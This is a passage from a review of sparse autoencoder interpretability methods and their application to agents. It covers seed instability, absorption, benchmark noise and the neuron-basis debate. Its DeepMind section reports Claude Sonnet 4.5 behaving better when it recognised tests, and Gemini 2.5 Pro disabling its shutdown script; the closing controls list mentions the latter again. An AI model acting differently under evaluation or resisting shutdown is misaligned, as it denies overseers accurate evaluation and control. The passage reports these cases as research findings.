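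The mismatch appeared in three language models and several autoencoder designs. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than top-k ones, even at the same sparsity. This is a concern for research on agents, because the Ms. Pac-Man, Sokoban and OpenVLA dictionaries all keep a fixed number of features active.

A feature that appears in only one dictionary can still be useful, because two dictionaries may divide the same activity differently and both rebuild it well. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a practical decomposition rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Finding the same feature with every seed also doesn't prove that the agent uses it. If the coin always lies against the wall, every seed may produce the same merged "coin by the wall" feature because the data and the penalty favour it.

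Studies of agents seem not to have compared autoencoders trained on the same network with different seeds. DuPlessie trained 24 dictionaries, each on a different Ms. Pac-Man network. When two dictionaries have different numbers of working features, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the networks and how much from the autoencoders' seeds. Training three autoencoders on one of those networks would have given a rough answer, and would have taken little compute for a layer of 512 neurons.

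### Splitting and absorption

Anthropic found that one base64 feature split into three as the dictionary grew. If this splitting eventually stopped at features that couldn't be divided further, a large enough dictionary might reveal the network's own units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on language models in two ways.

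The first experiment added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some of them improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others represented the same information as features the smaller dictionary already had, and could replace them. The second experiment trained a new autoencoder on the feature directions of an existing one, treating each direction as an activation. This split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the features in large ones are often combinations of simpler features.

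A large dictionary for an agent might have a single feature for "buzzsaw below while falling", while a small one might have separate features for the buzzsaw and the fall. Both are valid, but they lead to different experiments. Ablating the combined feature removes the agent's response to one situation, whereas ablating "buzzsaw" may affect every level with a buzzsaw. Taufeeque and colleagues tried several dictionary sizes on the Sokoban agent but described the features of only one, and nobody seems to have applied either of Leask and colleagues' tests to an agent.

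Absorption, a related problem, can make the results of an ablation misleading. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a "math" feature that stays inactive on text about algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature is active there. The penalty on total feature strength encourages this. Suppose "enemy" has the direction (1, 0), "flying" has the direction (0, 1), and a flying enemy produces the activation (1, 1). A code with both features active at strength 1 has a penalty of 2λ. A single "flying enemy" feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) and strength 1.41 reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which "enemy" is active for every enemy except the flying ones. Training a top-k autoencoder creates a similar pressure, because the combined feature takes up one of the k places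 instead of two.

The strongest examples of "enemy" would all show enemies, so the label would look perfect. Ablating the feature on frames with a flying enemy would change nothing, because its strength there is already zero. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent doesn't treat flying enemies as enemies. Absorption may have contributed to the low recall of the Sokoban agent's "left" feature, but Taufeeque and colleagues didn't test for it, and nobody seems to have measured absorption in an agent.

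### How often a feature misses its own concept

Passages on which a feature is active don't show which cases it misses. To find those, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a feature was active and had it generate ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it is active. The prompt didn't include a label for the feature, so a badly worded label couldn't lower the score.

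One study sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary trained on Gemma 2 2B, which has about a million. It dropped features that were too rare to give 15 examples and those that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061. Of these, 1,347 had label scores of at least 0.9. Among these well-labelled features, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

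The generated passages might have failed to activate the feature because the language model wrote poor imitations of its real examples. To check, people compared passages with the real examples without knowing where the passages came from. They judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages on which the feature was active. Poor imitation therefore doesn't explain most of the failures.

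Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but "many" overstates their result of 82 out of 1,347, or 6%. Each feature's score is also only a rough estimate, because it is based on ten passages. A feature that responds to 70% of suitable text would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time by chance, though it would almost never score 0.2 or less. However, the filtering removed about four-fifths of the sample, including the rarest features, so the result provides little evidence about those features.

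Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, across seven autoencoder designs. Researchers who enlarge a dictionary to find more specific features may therefore get less reliable ones. The comparison is a little uneven, because in one family the filters removed 51% of features at the smallest dictionary size and 79% at the largest.

No study of an agent seems to have used this method, but the equivalent is easier in a game because the experimenter can place an enemy anywhere on the screen and doesn't need a language model to imitate anything. MIND calculates a similar measure, recall on new episodes, but only for concepts that someone has listed in advance.

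### Unreliable benchmarks

Someone choosing an autoencoder for an agent would probably compare how different designs score on language models. The standard set of tests is SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of its evaluations and found two unfit for use.

He began by scoring the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds, so any variation had to come from the test. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single scores need to differ by about

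2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before one can call the difference real at the usual 95% level. The table gives four of the results.

| Test | Average score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept from five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Changing a fact about a city (*RAVEL*) | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
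| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most relevant to one class, such as one profession, and checks whether this degrades the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes. In the table's setting, a single comparison would be meaningful only if one autoencoder scored almost double the average.

Chanin also scored autoencoders at many points during their training. With 500 features removed, scores on targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal got worse the longer an autoencoder trained. Spurious correlation removal automates the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier of professions. At its standard setting of ten features, its scores also declined during training for two of four autoencoders. On synthetic activations with known features, its scores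 were negatively correlated with true quality when it removed many features. The automated test is therefore a poor way to rank dictionaries, but these failures don't undo the original experiment, in which a person chose the features by their labels.

The other tests often failed to detect small differences. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the variants from noise. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which can be good even when the features aren't. The tests agreed moderately on the ranking when the autoencoders were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but barely agreed when they were similar, with an average of 0.08.

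Studies of agents mostly use their own measures, such as the coverage score for the Game of Hidden Rules, and no comparable audit of these measures seems to exist. Anyone who invents such a measure could at least check that it rises as the autoencoder trains and gives nearly the same result when repeated. The Sokoban agent would also be a good test case, because researchers already know much of what a good dictionary for it should contain.

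### Losing to a simple classifier

The most reliable test in Chanin's audit uses 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who asked in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* whether features help to detect a chosen concept. *Position* summarises their experiment, in which one task was to tell whether a name belonged to a basketball player and another was to tell whether a tweet was happy. For each task, the researchers trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and another on the autoencoder's features. They repeated the comparison with few examples, with unequal classes and with wrong labels in the training data. The classifier trained on features didn't do better in any of these settings.

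*Position* attributes this to the fact that a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. But a classifier with few examples can benefit from losing information if what remains is better organised, and readable features were supposed to provide that organisation. This benefit had a fair chance of appearing in the tests with scarce and noisy data, so the features' failure there counts against them more than their failure on plentiful data.

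Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 500 concepts and also tried steering. Four simpler methods detected concepts better than the autoencoder did, and both prompting and fine-tuning were better at getting a concept into the model's output.

The results on agents look much the same, although few researchers set out to test this. In both MIND and the work by Rogers and colleagues, features predicted robot failures about as well as raw activations did. In Sokoban, single channels identified the next move better than the features did.

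Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and announced in 2025 that it would give them less priority. The team explains why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025. It had predicted that a classifier with a few readable features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. The team regrets measuring progress by how well a dictionary reconstructs activations at a given sparsity, because it couldn't say what a somewhat lower error would let anyone do. It would now start with a concrete task that can show whether a method works. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes the change as a move away from aiming to understand whole networks.

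The main example from DeepMind's team is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model misbehaved in 0% of certain tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When the auditors subtracted a steering vector for "this is an evaluation" from its activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. According to DeepMind's team, sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector.

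Another example involves an agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned from the environment that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the task, the model allowed the shutdown every time. This experiment tests a specific explanation of the behaviour by changing the agent's instructions, without any dictionary, though it doesn't reveal the mechanism inside the network.

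Some researchers objected to the new direction. One commenter argued that choosing projects by their expected usefulness discourages the open-ended work that has often led to scientific breakthroughs. The team accepts that this may be true and says its members disagree about how much of that work to support. Its claim is about where an additional researcher would do the most good, and the poor results don't show that better dictionaries are impossible.

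### Discovery and testing

*Position* responds to the negative results by arguing that a dictionary is more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. Detection and steering begin with a concept the researcher has already chosen, so a labelled dataset or a prompt can be enough. With a dictionary, the researcher can list the features that predict which headlines people click on, for example, and find "surprise" among them. The concept may be a familiar one, as long as the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand. DeepMind's team largely agrees, and credits sparse autoencoders with helping to find a model's hidden goal, signs of planning, and features for whether a model knows facts about a person or thing.

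Explaining an agent involves both discovering unknown concepts and testing known ones. A researcher asking whether a CoinRun agent follows the coin or the wall already has both concepts, so moving the coin or training a probe is likely to work better than searching a dictionary. But if the agent fails and nobody knows what it was responding to, the researcher first has to discover the concept. Once a feature suggests an answer, the researcher can test it with probes, interventions and new levels.

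Dictionary features led researchers to notice the duplicate diary entries in Diplomacy and the Sokoban network's direct representation of its next move. But the features that the Sokoban researchers described did not capture the network's plan, which they had found with probes for a concept they already suspected. In Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden motive, natural language autoencoders led to the common cause more often.

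The earlier controls matter more when a dictionary is used to discover concepts than when it is used to detect known ones. Labelled data will expose a bad feature in a detection task, but a discovered feature can't be checked until someone runs a further experiment, and a dictionary trained with a different seed might have produced different candidates. Absorption can also hide a general concept from the list altogether. A dictionary can supply candidates, but failing to find a concept in one is poor evidence that the agent doesn't use it.

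### Are the neurons readable already?

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers may not need a dictionary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped make the case for superposition that he now disputes. He attributes most neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts to badly designed networks, weak tools, or observers who missed what a neuron's examples had in common.

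His best-known case is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V-shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because a clever enough observer can find something in common between almost any two pictures.

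He attributes other odd mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually acquires related meanings. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, have one main job, though many also respond to a few closely connected things. About 7% combine two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. He calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis.

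A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A neuron with one main job when positive and an unrelated one when negative therefore counts as two successes. If the two poles were independent, both would have one main job in about 81% of neurons, and even in those neurons the two jobs could differ.

In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the Qwen estimate in his newsletter thezvi, warns that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement. Cammarata's new look at GPT-2 XL is a closer comparison. He judged about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons to have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, and the larger uncertainty is whether "one main meaning" is as strict as the 2023 standard.

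Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher…* (2026), several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. He also worries that a good description of a neuron may be incomplete, since a neuron for pointed objects might play a part in something different when another neuron is also active.

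Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the sparsity figures come from one model, where keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen parts of each layer raised the loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same increase in loss. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is readable, a person would have many more to read in the larger model.

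Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron was active for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron added the word "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is better evidence than a list of activating examples because it concerns what the neuron does. It also answers a narrower question, because a neuron that added unrelated concepts in different contexts would not count against this finding.

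In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. The researchers also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. That would be convenient for studying reinforcement learning, because researchers wouldn't have to check whether a new dictionary had renumbered or redefined the features.

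A dictionary's advantage over neurons may also depend on the details of the method. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of a model's performance on verb agreement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that, with a different tracing method, about 100 were enough to control behaviour on the same benchmark.

None of these audits covered an agent trained by reward. The CoinRun, maze and Sokoban agents are convolutional networks, like InceptionV1, and their readable channels fit Cammarata's view. Even if he is right about these networks, "one main job" is a label that a researcher would still have to test by intervention.

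### Controls for a study of an agent

- Train one dictionary on an untrained copy of the agent and another with its directions fixed at random, then label both in the same way as the real one. In language models, average label scores barely distinguished such controls from ordinary dictionaries.
- Train several dictionaries with different seeds and at least two sizes, and say which features recur. Only 30% did so in Llama 3 8B, and larger dictionaries contained compounds like the Einstein feature.
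- Build new frames that fit the label, including unusual cases such as flying enemies, and count how often the feature is inactive. Some features with excellent labels missed most of the text that fitted them.
- Before concluding from an ablation that the agent ignores a concept, look for more specific features that have absorbed it and ablate those too.
- Score single neurons or channels and a linear probe on the same held-out episodes. Features gave no advantage over raw activations in the tests on 113 datasets.
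- Repeat every score with several seeds and report the spread, since one standard benchmark varied by almost a quarter of its average when nothing had changed but the seed.
- Try changing the level or the instructions first. For Gemini's resistance to shutdown, one clearer sentence in the prompt tested the explanation.
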